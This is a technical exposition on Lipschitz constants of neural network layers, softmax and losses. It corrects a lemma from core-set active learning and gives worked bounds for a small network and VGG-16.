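Gouk and colleagues state that max-pooling has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and that most pooling operations have a constant of at most 1 in every p-norm, without requiring that the pooling windows don't overlap. They argue that the slope of a maximum is at most 1. This is true of each output on its own but does not account for several outputs changing together. Pauli and colleagues give the value 1 specifically for a stride equal to the window width, where the windows don't overlap. Avant and Morgansen remark that the literature sometimes overlooks the effect of overlap.

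The bound should count the overlaps between pooling windows, as the example of the single raised pixel proves. Ignoring them underestimates the Lipschitz constant, which can make a guarantee false.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves a rule for layers that compute each output from a window of inputs. If the calculation in each window has Lipschitz constant at most L, and no input entry belongs to more than n windows, then the layer has constant at most √n times L. The maximum has constant 1, so max-pooling has constant at most √n. The factor of 3 in the *Fantastic Four* bound for three-by-three convolutions comes from the same count, since an entry can belong to nine windows.

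In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) modify an object detector, a network that locates and names objects in an image, so that most of its layers have a constant of at most 1. They keep one max-pooling layer from the original detector, with three-by-three windows and a stride of 1, and use the count to assign it a constant of 3. They accept this because the layer only multiplies the network's overall bound by a fixed number.

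### Average pooling

Average pooling replaces each k-by-k window with its mean. Among changes to a window with a given 2-norm, the mean moves most when all k² entries change by the same amount c. That change has 2-norm kc and moves the mean by c, so the Lipschitz constant for non-overlapping windows is 1/k, or 1/2 for the common two-by-two window. In the max norm, the constant is 1.

If the windows overlap, Tsuzuku and colleagues' rule gives the bound √m/k. For three-by-three windows, this is 2/3 at stride 2 and 1 at stride 1. The stride-2 bound is somewhat loose, since the exact Lipschitz constant stays below 5/9 and approaches it on large images.

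Replacing max-pooling with average pooling can reduce the product bound. VGG-16 has five pooling layers, so with the same weights the bound would fall by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. However, averaging weakens strong isolated signals. A window containing (4, 0, 0, 0) has the same mean as one containing (1, 1, 1, 1), so later layers can't distinguish a strong response at one point from a weak response everywhere. Max-pooling does distinguish them, although it ignores everything in a window except the largest value. Training can also undo the reduction if later layers learn larger weights that restore the original scale.

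### 2-norm pooling and gradient preservation

2-norm pooling replaces each window by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so a window containing (3, 4) becomes 5. The reverse triangle inequality gives a Lipschitz constant of 1 for separate windows and at most √m for overlapping ones.

Networks with a strict limit on their Lipschitz constant often use 2-norm pooling because it can preserve gradient norms. During backpropagation, each layer multiplies the gradient of the loss by the transpose of its Jacobian, and a layer preserves gradient norms if this leaves the gradient's length unchanged. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, no layer can lengthen the gradient, so if one layer shortens it, the others cannot restore its length. Lébé and colleagues credit Anil and colleagues with observing that this shrinkage limits which functions such networks can represent.

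When pooling windows do not overlap, max-pooling preserves the gradient's norm, and so does 2-norm pooling except at windows that contain only zeros. Max-pooling passes the gradient to only one entry in each window, while 2-norm pooling spreads it over all the entries in proportion to their size. Average pooling over k-by-k windows divides the norm by k.

*Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2021) describes 2-norm pooling as a norm-preserving form of average pooling. When all the entries in a k-by-k window are equal and positive, it returns k times their mean. But it loses different information from average pooling. It maps (3, 4), (−3, 4) and (5, 0) all to 5, so later layers receive neither the signs of the entries nor their relative sizes.

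### GroupSort

ReLU does not preserve gradient norms because it sets the gradient to zero wherever its input is negative. An alternative, GroupSort, divides the entries into groups and sorts each group in ascending order. With groups of two, it turns (3, −2) into (−2, 3), whereas ReLU turns it into (3, 0). Serrurier and colleagues use two versions, one that sorts pairs and one that sorts the whole vector.

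For inputs with the same ordering, GroupSort acts as a permutation matrix, which leaves every p-norm unchanged. It is continuous because two entries are equal at the point where they swap. The straight-line argument for max-pooling therefore applies, and its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 in every p-norm.

The absolute value function |x| shows how the choice of activation affects what a constrained network can represent. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. A network with two weighted layers, each with a spectral norm of 1, can compute it exactly using GroupSort:

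$$x \;\to\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(x,\,-x) \;\to\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(-|x|,\,|x|) \;\to\; |x|.$$

The first step multiplies x by the weights (1, −1)/√2, the second sorts the two entries, and the third multiplies them by (−1, 1)/√2 and adds the results. If ReLU replaces sorting, it sets the negative entry to zero, and final weights of (1, 1)/√2 give only |x|/2. An ordinary ReLU network can recover |x| by doubling the weights in one layer, but its product bound then rises to 2, twice the true constant. A network that must keep the norm of every layer at 1 cannot do this.

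GroupSort also discards information, because it gives the same output for (3, −2) and (−2, 3). ReLU distinguishes these inputs but gives the same output for (3, −2) and (3, −5). Sorting has an advantage when the design fixes the Lipschitz constant in advance. Without that constraint, there is little reason to prefer it, because larger weights can compensate for what ReLU removes. According to Lébé and colleagues, Anil and colleagues showed that activations such as GroupSort can make constrained networks more accurate and robust and let them represent a wider range of functions.

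Gradient-preserving layers do not fully offset the accuracy lost to the Lipschitz constraint. The LipSSD detector uses GroupSort throughout and 2-norm pooling where the pooling windows do not overlap, but Lébé and colleagues leave the part that predicts each object's position and size unconstrained. They consider how well Lipschitz-constrained networks can represent functions with such numerical outputs an open question. For Pascal VOC, a difficult set of everyday photographs, they built a version that rescales the outputs of the convolutions. This version detects objects more accurately but has a larger Lipschitz constant.

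## Bounding the softmax and the loss

Lemma 1 gives a factor of √(C−1)/C for softmax, but the factor should be 1/2. Its factor of 1 for the distance between the softmax output and the label is correct.

### The softmax Jacobian

For logits z, the softmax probabilities are

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Raising $z_i$ increases both the numerator and the total, and the quotient rule gives a slope of $p_i(1-p_i)$. Raising a different logit $z_j$ increases only the total, so $p_i$ falls, with slope $-p_ip_j$. In matrix form, the Jacobian is

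$$J=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}.$$

Here diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $pp^{\top}$ has the entry $p_ip_j$ in row i and column j. For the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09,

$$J\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.22&-0.16&-0.06\\-0.16&0.18&-0.02\\-0.06&-0.02&0.08\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of the softmax Jacobian sums to zero because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The Jacobian's spectral norm at these logits is about 0.37, which is the local Lipschitz constant of softmax there.

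### Why the constant is 1/2

Nair starts from the row sums. The absolute values in row i add up to

$$p_i(1-p_i)+p_i\sum_{j\ne i}p_j=2p_i(1-p_i),$$

which is at most 1/2, with equality when $p_i$ = 1/2. The matrix is symmetric, so its column sums obey the same limit. The repaired weight-sum bound for convolutional layers combined row and column sums in the 2-norm, and Nair uses its general form. With q as the exponent of the norm, since p now stands for the probabilities,

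$$\|J\|_q\le\|J\|_1^{1/q}\,\|J\|_\infty^{1-1/q}\le\tfrac12 .$$

The bound holds for every set of logits, so softmax has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/2 in all these norms.

No bound smaller than 1/2 holds. In the max norm and the 1-norm, the Jacobian of softmax has norm 1/2 whenever one class has probability exactly 1/2. With ten classes, the logits (ln 9, 0, …, 0) give one class probability 1/2 and the other nine 1/18 each. The spectral norm at that point is only about 0.28. With more than two classes, the spectral norm approaches 1/2 as two tied classes take nearly all the probability, but it never reaches 1/2 because softmax never gives a class probability zero. For ten logits, two at 0 and eight at −20, Nair found a small change that softmax multiplies by 0.49999995 in the 2-norm.

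Luo and colleagues give a separate proof for the 2-norm that explains why a tie is the worst case. Let v be a change in the logits with 2-norm 1. The product $v^{\top}Jv$ is the variance of a random number that equals $v_i$ with probability $p_i$, and the spectral norm of J is the largest such variance over all v. A random number in an interval of width w has variance at most w²/4, and the entries of v can differ by at most √2, so the variance is at most 1/2. To approach this limit, v must raise one logit and lower another by the same amount, and each of those two classes must have about half the probability.

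The upper bound in the 2-norm is much older than Nair's paper. J is also the second derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logits. Böhning (1992), in *Multinomial Logistic Regression Algorithm*, used a global bound on second derivatives to fit what is effectively a softmax classifier with one weighted layer. *Let's Make Block Coordinate Descent Converge Faster* (2017) states Böhning's bound as ½(I − 11ᵀ/C), whose largest eigenvalue is 1/2. Here I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Nair added the other norms and the proof that 1/2 is the smallest possible constant.

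Many papers, including the one by Gouk and colleagues, nevertheless use 1 as the Lipschitz constant, which is valid but twice as large as necessary. Nair also cites a paper that gives 1/4, which is too small because it is only the largest value any single entry of J can take.

Nair randomly changed the logits of ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, for 25,000 images. The ratio of the change in the softmax output to the change in the logits was well below 1/2. This agrees with the theorem but tests the worst case only weakly, because a random change to a hundred or more logits rarely points in the direction in which the softmax output changes most.

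### The lemma's class factor

Sener and Savarese can validly use the Frobenius norm of J, because it is never smaller than the spectral norm. But they wrongly place its maximum at the uniform distribution, where every class has probability 1/C. As the probabilities of two classes each approach 1/2, the Frobenius norm also approaches 1/2, which is larger than its value at the uniform distribution whenever there are more than two classes. With many classes, the softmax has low sensitivity at the uniform distribution, where the spectral norm of J is only 1/C.

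| Classes | Lemma's factor | True constant | True constant divided by lemma's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.0995 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.5 | 15.8 |

According to the lemma's formula, the loss becomes less sensitive as classes are added. But a classifier with a thousand classes can still split nearly all its probability evenly between two, and it then behaves like a two-class classifier.

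A single-layer network can violate the lemma's bound. Suppose the layer copies ten inputs to ten logits. Each neuron has one incoming weight of 1, so α = 1, and the spectral norm is also 1. The errors in the lemma's steps for weighted layers and max-pooling therefore don't affect this example, and the lemma's constant is 0.3.

For the input (20, 20, 0, …, 0), the first two classes each have a probability of almost exactly 1/2. If the first class is correct, the loss is about 0.7071. Raising the first entry by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 changes the input by 0.1414 in the 2-norm. The probability of the first class rises to 0.5498 and the loss falls to 0.6366. This change of 0.0705 in the loss exceeds the lemma's bound of 0.3 × 0.1414 = 0.0424. The ratio of the change in loss to the change in input is 0.498, and it approaches 1/2 for smaller steps.

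A lead much smaller than 20 is also enough to break the limit of 0.3 for softmax. If two tied logits exceed the other eight by g, and a small change raises one of the pair and lowers the other equally, softmax multiplies the size of that change by 1/(2 + 8e⁻ᵍ). This factor is already 0.32 at g = 2.

With two classes, the uniform distribution and the two-way tie are the same point, so the lemma's factor is exact.

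### Distance to the label

The distance to a fixed label has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so softmax followed by this loss has a constant of at most 1/2. The ten-input example shows that this constant is exactly 1/2.

If y is the correct class, the square of the loss is $(1-p_y)^2$ plus the squares of the other probabilities. This sum approaches its upper limit of 2 when a single wrong class has nearly all the probability. The loss therefore stays below √2, and a Lipschitz bound that allows it to change by √2 or more is vacuous.

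*Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) uses another bounded loss, $1-p_y$. For a classifier with one weighted layer, the Lipschitz constant of this loss with respect to the input is a quarter of the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors. With respect to the logits, the constant is √2/4, or about 0.35. Equilbey points out that this loss never reaches zero. Neither do the 2-norm loss and cross-entropy, so a theorem that assumes zero loss on the labelled images can apply to these losses only approximately.

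### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy ($-\log p_y$) has no Lipschitz constant as a function of the probabilities, because its slope, $-1/p_y$, is unbounded as $p_y$ approaches zero. Raising $p_y$ from 0.001 to 0.002 lowers the loss by 0.69, which is 693 times the change in $p_y$. *Towards Understanding Multi-Round Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) avoids this by keeping every probability above some ε, which gives a constant of 1/ε.

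It is better to treat softmax and cross-entropy as one function of the logits:

$$\ell(z,y)=-z_y+\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

For logits z and correct class y, the cross-entropy loss is $\log \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$. The gradient of the first term is the list of softmax probabilities p, and the term $-z_y$ subtracts 1 from the entry for the correct class. If y also stands for the label written as a list of probabilities, the gradient is p − y. Two lists of probabilities are never more than √2 apart in the 2-norm, so cross-entropy is √2-Lipschitz in the logits. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives this proof. Multiplying separate constants for softmax and the logarithm gives a much looser bound. If every probability is at least ε = 0.001, the constants are 1/2 and 1,000, and their product is 500.

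The Lipschitz constant of cross-entropy combined with softmax depends on the norm. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) proves a general formula that gives 1 in the 1-norm, √2 in the 2-norm and 2 in the max norm. It is easy to confuse this result with a claim about cross-entropy alone. An appendix to *DirMixE* (2024) corrects an earlier draft on this point, explaining that the Lipschitz property belongs to the combination.

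The length of the cross-entropy gradient p − y equals the 2-norm loss of Lemma 1. Cross-entropy is therefore steepest when the network assigns almost all the probability to one wrong class. The 2-norm loss is close to its maximum and almost flat there, and is steepest when the network splits the probability evenly between the correct class and one other.

### Extending the lemma to cross-entropy

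Sener and Savarese's remark that their theory does not extend to cross-entropy is correct for their proof as written. The proof bounds the change in the probabilities and then the resulting change in the loss, but cross-entropy has no Lipschitz constant as a function of the probabilities. The Lipschitz property still extends easily to cross-entropy if the loss is bounded directly from the logits. If K bounds the constant of the network up to the logits, the 2-norm loss has constant at most K/2 and cross-entropy has constant at most √2 K, which is 2.8 times as large. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) stated the constants √2 and 2 for cross-entropy in the 2-norm and the max norm in *Parseval Networks*, before Sener and Savarese's lemma appeared at ICLR in 2018.

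An upper limit on the loss, which Sener and Savarese's theorem about the pool also requires, is the harder condition to meet. The 2-norm loss has an upper limit for every network, but any upper limit on cross-entropy depends on the inputs and the weights. Cisse and colleagues assume a bounded set of inputs and a finite maximum loss. Their maximum also covers all the weights under consideration, so the weights need limits too.

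For one trained network and pixel values between 0 and 1, the maximum is finite but can be very large. Two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels are at most √3072, or about 55, apart. If the logits have a Lipschitz constant of 10, the bound on the difference in cross-entropy between two such images is √2 × 10 × 55, or about 780. A theorem about the pool that used this number would be valid but probably not useful.

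### The 0–1 error

The 0–1 error is 0 if the predicted class is correct and 1 if it is wrong. It is not Lipschitz because it jumps at the boundary between classes. Changing the two largest logits from (20.001, 20) to (20, 20.001) moves them by only 0.0014 but can change the error by 1, and much smaller changes can cause the same jump.

Equilbey notes that, on a finite pool of distinct images, the 0–1 error does satisfy the Lipschitz inequality between each unlabelled image and its nearest labelled one. The constant is 1 divided by the smallest such distance. But this constant times the distance for any unlabelled image is at least 1, so the bound is vacuous.

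A Lipschitz loss can still limit the number of errors. If the network prefers a wrong class j, then $p_j\ge p_y$, so $p_y$ is at most 1/2 and

$$\|p-y\|_2^2\ \ge\ (1-p_y)^2+p_j^2\ \ge\ (1-p_y)^2+p_y^2\ \ge\ \tfrac12 .$$

Every misclassified image therefore has a 2-norm loss of at least 1/√2, or about 0.71, and a cross-entropy of at least log 2, or about 0.69. The share of misclassified images is at most √2 times the average 2-norm loss.

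| Loss | Upper limit | Constant in the logits (2-norm) | Steepest when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the label | √2 | 1/2 | the correct class ties with one other |
| 1 − p_y | 1 | √2/4 | the correct class ties with one other |
| Cross-entropy | none | √2 | the network is confidently wrong |
| 0–1 error | 1 | none | it jumps at the class boundary |

### Temperature

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a positive number T, the temperature, before softmax. It is usually used to calibrate the network, so that predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are right about 80% of the time. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) describes training the network first, then choosing the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a separate set of labelled images. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give about 0.51, 0.31 and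 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

If the logits are divided by a temperature T before the softmax, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the original logits is 1/(2T) for softmax and √2/T for cross-entropy. Nair tested the softmax formula on a program that chooses between two actions. At T = 1/4, the largest ratio of output change to logit change was 1.9996, compared with the bound of 2.

Raising the softmax temperature T can make the loss's Lipschitz constant arbitrarily small without making the predictions more stable. The margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, shrinks by the same factor T as the logits' Lipschitz constant. Chiron and colleagues show that T therefore cancels out of the distance within which the predicted class is guaranteed not to change.

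Temperature has a different effect when it is part of the training loss. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) notes that rescaling the logits inside the loss is equivalent to changing the network's Lipschitz constant. When Chiron and colleagues trained networks with different limits on this constant, a limit of about 32 gave the best calibration. A network trained with a limit of 1 needed its logits multiplied by only about 1.85 after training to calibrate it. They attribute the difference mainly to the lower accuracy of the more constrained network.

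Sener and Savarese say that α can be made arbitrarily small without changing the label of any data point. In a network without biases, shrinking the weights divides all the logits by the same number, as a high temperature does. Halving the weights in all sixteen layers of such a network divides the logits by 65,536. The predicted classes stay the same, but every probability moves towards 1/C. With ten classes, the 2-norm loss approaches √0.9, or about 0.95, on every image, including labelled ones that the network classifies correctly. The loss then has a very small Lipschitz constant because it is almost equally high everywhere.

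## Combining the layers into one bound, with a worked example

Multiplying the constants of the layers, the softmax and the loss gives a corrected version of Lemma 1. It has two forms, one in the 2-norm and one in the max norm.

### The corrected lemma

Let n be the number of layers with weights and $W_i$ the matrix of the i-th such layer. For the j-th max-pooling layer, let $m_j$ be the largest number of windows that share one entry. If two images x and x̃ have the same label y, and the network has the same weights w for both, then

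$$|\,l(x,y;w)-l(\tilde x,y;w)\,| \le \tfrac12\,\prod_{i=1}^{n}\|W_i\|_2\;\prod_j\sqrt{m_j}\;\|x-\tilde x\|_2 .$$

The 1/2 is the Lipschitz constant of softmax. ReLU and the distance to the label each contribute a factor of 1. For cross-entropy, √2 replaces the 1/2.

In the max norm, the lemma's own formula survives with a different factor in front:

$$|\,l(x,y;w)-l(\tilde x,y;w)\,| \le \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\alpha^{n}\,\|x-\tilde x\|_\infty .$$

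The pooling layers add no factor to the bound because Bartlett and colleagues' general constant for max-pooling equals 1 in the max norm, even when the windows overlap. Each logit therefore changes by at most αⁿ times the largest change to any pixel.

The last step must convert a max-norm change in the logits into a 2-norm change in the loss. The constant of 1/2 that Nair proved for the max norm is not enough, because the 2-norm of C numbers can be √C times their max norm. Measuring the probabilities in the 1-norm is better. *Optimal Approximation -- Smoothness Tradeoffs for Soft-Max Functions* (2020) shows that the constant of softmax then lies between 1/2 and 2, and is exactly 1 when the logits are measured in the max norm.

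To see this, let v be a small change in the logits with entries between −1 and 1. The probability of class i changes at the rate $p_i(v_i-\bar v)$, where $\bar v$ is the average of the entries of v weighted by the probabilities. The 1-norm of this change is

$$\sum_i p_i\,|v_i-\bar v| ,$$

the average distance of a random number from its mean. This never exceeds the standard deviation, and a random number between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1. The sum equals 1 when half the probability belongs to classes with $v_i=1$ and half to classes with $v_i=-1$.

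This already bounds the change in the loss by αⁿ times the max-norm distance, since the 2-norm never exceeds the 1-norm. The factor 1/√2 comes from probabilities summing to 1. If their total change is at most 1, the increases and the decreases each add up to at most 1/2. The squares then add up to at most 1/4 + 1/4, so the 2-norm is at most 1/√2.

The max norm of a change is never larger than its 2-norm, so the second inequality still holds with $\|x-\tilde x\|_2$ on the right. The only change needed in the lemma's statement is therefore to replace the factor √(C−1)/C with 1/√2, although the proof has to use the max norm.

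No smaller factor works for every network. Suppose a single layer with two classes maps its one input x to the logits x and −x. Then α = 1, and the slope of the loss at x = 0 has size 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the lemma's formula gives a bound of 0.5. The lemma can therefore fail even for two classes, where its constant for softmax is right.

Both inequalities hold for the same network, so one can compute both bounds and keep the smaller. For a layer that copies one input to 64 logits, the weight-sum form gives 0.71 and the spectral norm gives 4. In large networks with random weights, the spectral norms give a much smaller bound than the weight sums.

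### A small network

The example is a classifier for 32 by 32 greyscale images. Its first convolution applies the filter (1, 1, −1) along each row, so its spectral norm is at most √5 (about 2.24). A ReLU follows, and then max-pooling with three-by-three windows and a stride of 2, which has a Lipschitz constant of 2. A second convolution has norm 1.5, and a fully connected layer has norm 3. The table shows the bound on the change after each layer when the input changes by 0.01 in the 2-norm.

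| Step | Factor | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Image | | 0.0100 |
| First convolution | 2.24 | 0.0224 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0.0224 |
| Max-pooling | 2 | 0.0448 |
| Second convolution | 1.5 | 0.0672 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0.0672 |
| Fully connected layer | 3 | 0.2016 |
| Softmax | 1/2 | 0.1008 |
| Distance to the label | 1 | 0.1008 |

The bound on the loss's Lipschitz constant is the product of the factors, about 10.1. For cross-entropy, the bound is √2 × 20.16, or about 28.5.

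The 2-norm loss stays below √2, so a constant of 10.1 is informative only for images less than 0.14 apart. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, changing every pixel by one step moves the image a distance of 32/255, or about 0.125. The bound on the change in loss is then 1.26, just below √2. Changing every pixel by two steps pushes the bound above √2, making it vacuous, even though few people would notice the difference between the images.

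### VGG-16 before training

The gap between the two forms is much larger in a deep network. The following figures for VGG-16 are this report's own estimates, calculated from a formula for the network's initial weights.

Sener and Savarese trained VGG-16 on CIFAR, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs. They set the starting weights of its convolutions by He initialisation, a standard method that draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/k, where k is the number of inputs to the neuron. The estimate assumes that the fully connected layers are initialised the same way, that the hidden ones have 512 neurons each, and that the network has ten classes and no batch normalisation.

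The average absolute value of such a weight is √(2/k) × √(2/π). Adding up k of them gives a typical weight sum of

$$k\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}=2\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi}} .$$

A neuron in the widest convolutions takes input from nine positions in each of 512 channels, so k = 4,608 and the weight sum is about 77.

For the spectral norm, a fact about random matrices helps: if the entries are independent with standard deviation s, the norm of a large matrix with r rows and c columns is close to s(√r + √c). A three-by-three convolution acts on each frequency as a small matrix whose entries combine nine weights, so s is three times the standard deviation of one weight. Substituting the He variance gives

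$$\|W\|_2\approx\sqrt2\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{out}}}{c_{\text{in}}}}\right),$$

where $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output channels. The same formula holds for a fully connected layer. As a check, the version for standard normal weights gives 48 for a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, close to the 49.35 that Grishina and colleagues computed.

| Layers | Number of layers | Inputs per neuron (k) | Weight sum | Spectral norm |
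|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 3 to 64 channels | 1 | 27 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Convolution, 64 to 64 | 1 | 576 | 27.1 | 2.8 |
| Convolution, 64 to 128 | 1 | 576 | 27.1 | 3.4 |
| Convolution, 128 to 128 | 1 | 1,152 | 38.3 | 2.8 |
| Convolution, 128 to 256 | 1 | 1,152 | 38.3 | 3.4 |
| Convolution, 256 to 256 | 2 | 2,304 | 54.2 | 2.8 |
| Convolution, 256 to 512 | 1 | 2,304 | 54.2 | 3.4 |
| Convolution, 512 to 512 | 5 | 4,608 | 76.6 | 2.8 |
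| Fully connected, 512 to 512 | 2 | 512 | 25.5 | 2.8 |
| Fully connected, 512 to 10 | 1 | 512 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

The lemma raises the largest weight sum to the sixteenth power. Multiplying the layers' individual weight sums together gives a smaller bound that is also valid in the max norm.

| Method | Product over the layers | Bound for the 2-norm loss |
|---|---|---|
| One α for all layers | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 1.0 × 10³⁰ |
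| Each layer's own weight sum | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Each layer's spectral norm | 4.7 × 10⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁷ |

The table gives orders of magnitude. Using the largest weight sum in each layer instead of the typical one would multiply the second row by about 3, to roughly 10²⁶. The table also counts every filter in full, although the images in the last convolutions are only two pixels wide and part of each filter there always falls on padding. This can only raise the result.

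The weight sums give such a loose bound because they grow with the square root of the number of inputs, while the spectral norm stays at 2.8 for layers with equal numbers of input and output channels. A random layer's positive and negative weights mostly cancel, but the weight sum ignores their signs. The spectral norm is larger than the weight sum only in the first layer, which has three input channels and 64 output channels.

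Even the best of the three bounds is informative only for images within 6 × 10⁻⁸ of each other. Changing a single colour value by one of its 255 steps moves an image by 0.004, so the bound is vacuous for any two different photographs.

### Why the product grows so fast

A network with random weights is probably far less sensitive than this product suggests. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, studied fully connected ReLU networks with d inputs, one output, L hidden layers, random weights and no biases. They proved that, with high probability, the true Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm is

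$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}$$

up to a fixed factor, provided the layers are wide enough. Their weights follow a variant of He initialisation. According to *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023), one divides such bounds by √d to get the usual version, which leaves √ln(eL). This is 1 for one hidden layer and about 1.9 for fifteen. Over the same fourteen extra layers, a product of spectral norms of 2.8 grows by a factor of about two million.

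He initialisation explains the difference. Its variance of 2/k keeps the average squared length of the signal constant from layer to layer, because the weights double the squared length and ReLU then halves it. The product bound includes the doubling but gives ReLU a factor of 1, so it gains an extra factor of √2 per layer. The other factor of 2 in each norm of 2.8 comes from the direction that the layer stretches most, and a change arriving from the previous random layer rarely points that way.

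The theorem does not cover VGG-16, which is convolutional. It also requires a width of d L⁶ ln(eL) times an unspecified constant. For 3,072 inputs and fifteen hidden layers, that is more than 100 billion neurons per layer before multiplying by the constant. Training then changes the weights, so the gap for a trained network has to be measured separately.

### Conditions for the bound

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) lists the common components that are Lipschitz in a trained network with finite weights. With the corrected constants, the conditions for a valid bound are as follows.

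- The weights are finite and identical for both images. Retraining requires a new calculation.
- The network is deterministic. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, must be inactive, and batch normalisation must use its stored mean and variance.
- Both images have the same label in the loss.
- Every component has a finite constant, and neighbouring components use the same norm where they meet.
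- Each constant is exact or an upper bound. A value from power iteration that stopped early does not qualify.
- Where the network branches, the calculation adds or combines the constants of the branches instead of multiplying them.

Branches are common in modern classifiers. ResNet18, for example, has eight residual blocks, each of which adds its input x to the output φ(x) of a few layers. If φ has constant K, then by the triangle inequality the block has constant at most 1 + K. Even if every φ has constant 1, the bound for the eight blocks together is 2⁸ = 256. Some of the blocks apply a small convolution to x before the addition, and that convolution's norm then replaces the 1 in 1 + K.

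The true constant can be smaller than 1 + K because the branches may cancel. If φ(x) = −x/2, the block halves its input, so its constant is 1/2, but the rule gives 3/2.

Luo and colleagues prove that, for any arrangement of skip connections, multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the products gives a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Two residual blocks in sequence have four paths, so the bound is 1 + K₁ + K₂ + K₁K₂. This equals (1 + K₁)(1 + K₂), which is also the result of bounding each block separately and multiplying. Luo and colleagues describe working block by block as significantly tighter, but for a chain of blocks the two methods agree unless a better constant for a whole block is available. For networks that concatenate the outputs of two branches instead of adding them, they give a bound of √(K₁² + K₂²) on the combined constant in the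 2-norm.

Hard quantisation, which rounds the values passing between layers, breaks the global bound because it is discontinuous. Rounding to whole numbers sends 0.499 to 0 and 0.501 to 1, so the output changes by 500 times as much as the input, and this ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach 0.5 from either side. Schulte and Rügamer identify the same problem in sign functions and in layers that keep only the k largest values. Rounding the weights once, before the network runs, does not break the bound, because the rounded weights are still fixed and finite.

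Dot-product attention, the standard form of self-attention in transformers, is continuous but has no global constant. It replaces each input by a weighted average of all the inputs, with weights from a softmax of their products. Take three inputs s, t and −t, each a single number, and set all the trained weights to 1. The output for s averages the three inputs with weights from the softmax of s², st and −st. At s = 0, its slope with respect to s is

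$$\frac{2t^2+1}{3},$$

which is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. The slope has no limit as t grows. If the inputs stay within a fixed range, attention does have a finite constant there, so a local bound is still possible.

### Shrinking the weights

Sener and Savarese's remark that α can be made arbitrarily small holds if only the predicted labels must be preserved, even in a network with biases. Multiplying the weights of every layer by a positive number c, and the bias of the i-th layer by cⁱ, multiplies the logits by exactly cⁿ, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Similarly, *Pay attention to your loss* notes that dividing a network by its Lipschitz constant produces a 1-Lipschitz network with identical decisions. The paper also reports training a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so a small Lipschitz constant does not prevent a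 network from fitting arbitrary labels.

This changes the behaviour of the loss, although Sener and Savarese say it does not. Suppose an image has a logit of 10 for the correct class and 0 for each of the nine others.

| Logits multiplied by | Probability of the correct class | 2-norm loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |
| 1/2 | 0.943 | 0.060 |
| 1/10 | 0.232 | 0.810 |
| 1/100 | 0.109 | 0.939 |
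| towards 0 | towards 0.1 | towards 0.949 |

With C classes the limit is

$$\sqrt{\left(1-\tfrac1C\right)^2+(C-1)\tfrac{1}{C^2}}=\sqrt{\frac{C-1}{C}},$$

which is 0.995 for a hundred classes. Reducing α from 77 to 1 in the untrained VGG-16 would divide its logits by about 10³⁰. In ordinary computer arithmetic the ten probabilities would then be exactly equal, and only the logits would still show which class the network prefers.

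Shrinking the weights therefore gives up the zero loss on labelled images that Sener and Savarese's theorem assumes.

### A floor set by the distance between classes

A network with low loss on differently labelled images cannot have an arbitrarily small constant. Let $x_1$ have label a and $x_2$ have label b, with distance D between them, and suppose the network has zero loss on both. Its output for $x_1$ is then the list of probabilities for certain a, and its output for $x_2$ is the list for certain b. Now keep the label fixed at a. The loss is 0 at $x_1$ and √2 at $x_2$, so any Lipschitz constant K must satisfy

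$$K\ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt2}{D}.$$

Softmax never reaches exactly zero loss, but a similar bound holds if the loss on each image is at most ε. With the label fixed at a, the loss at $x_2$ is at least √2 − ε by the triangle inequality, so K ≥ (√2 − 2ε)/D. For example, adding 0.01 to every value of a small colour photograph moves it a distance of 0.55. If the two images are that far apart, near-zero loss on both requires K to be at least about 2.6. If the same image appears twice with different labels, D is 0 and no network can have zero loss on both copies.

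The floor disappears at ε = 1/√2, which is also the lowest loss a misclassified image can have. Correct labels therefore impose a floor only when the network is also confident in them.

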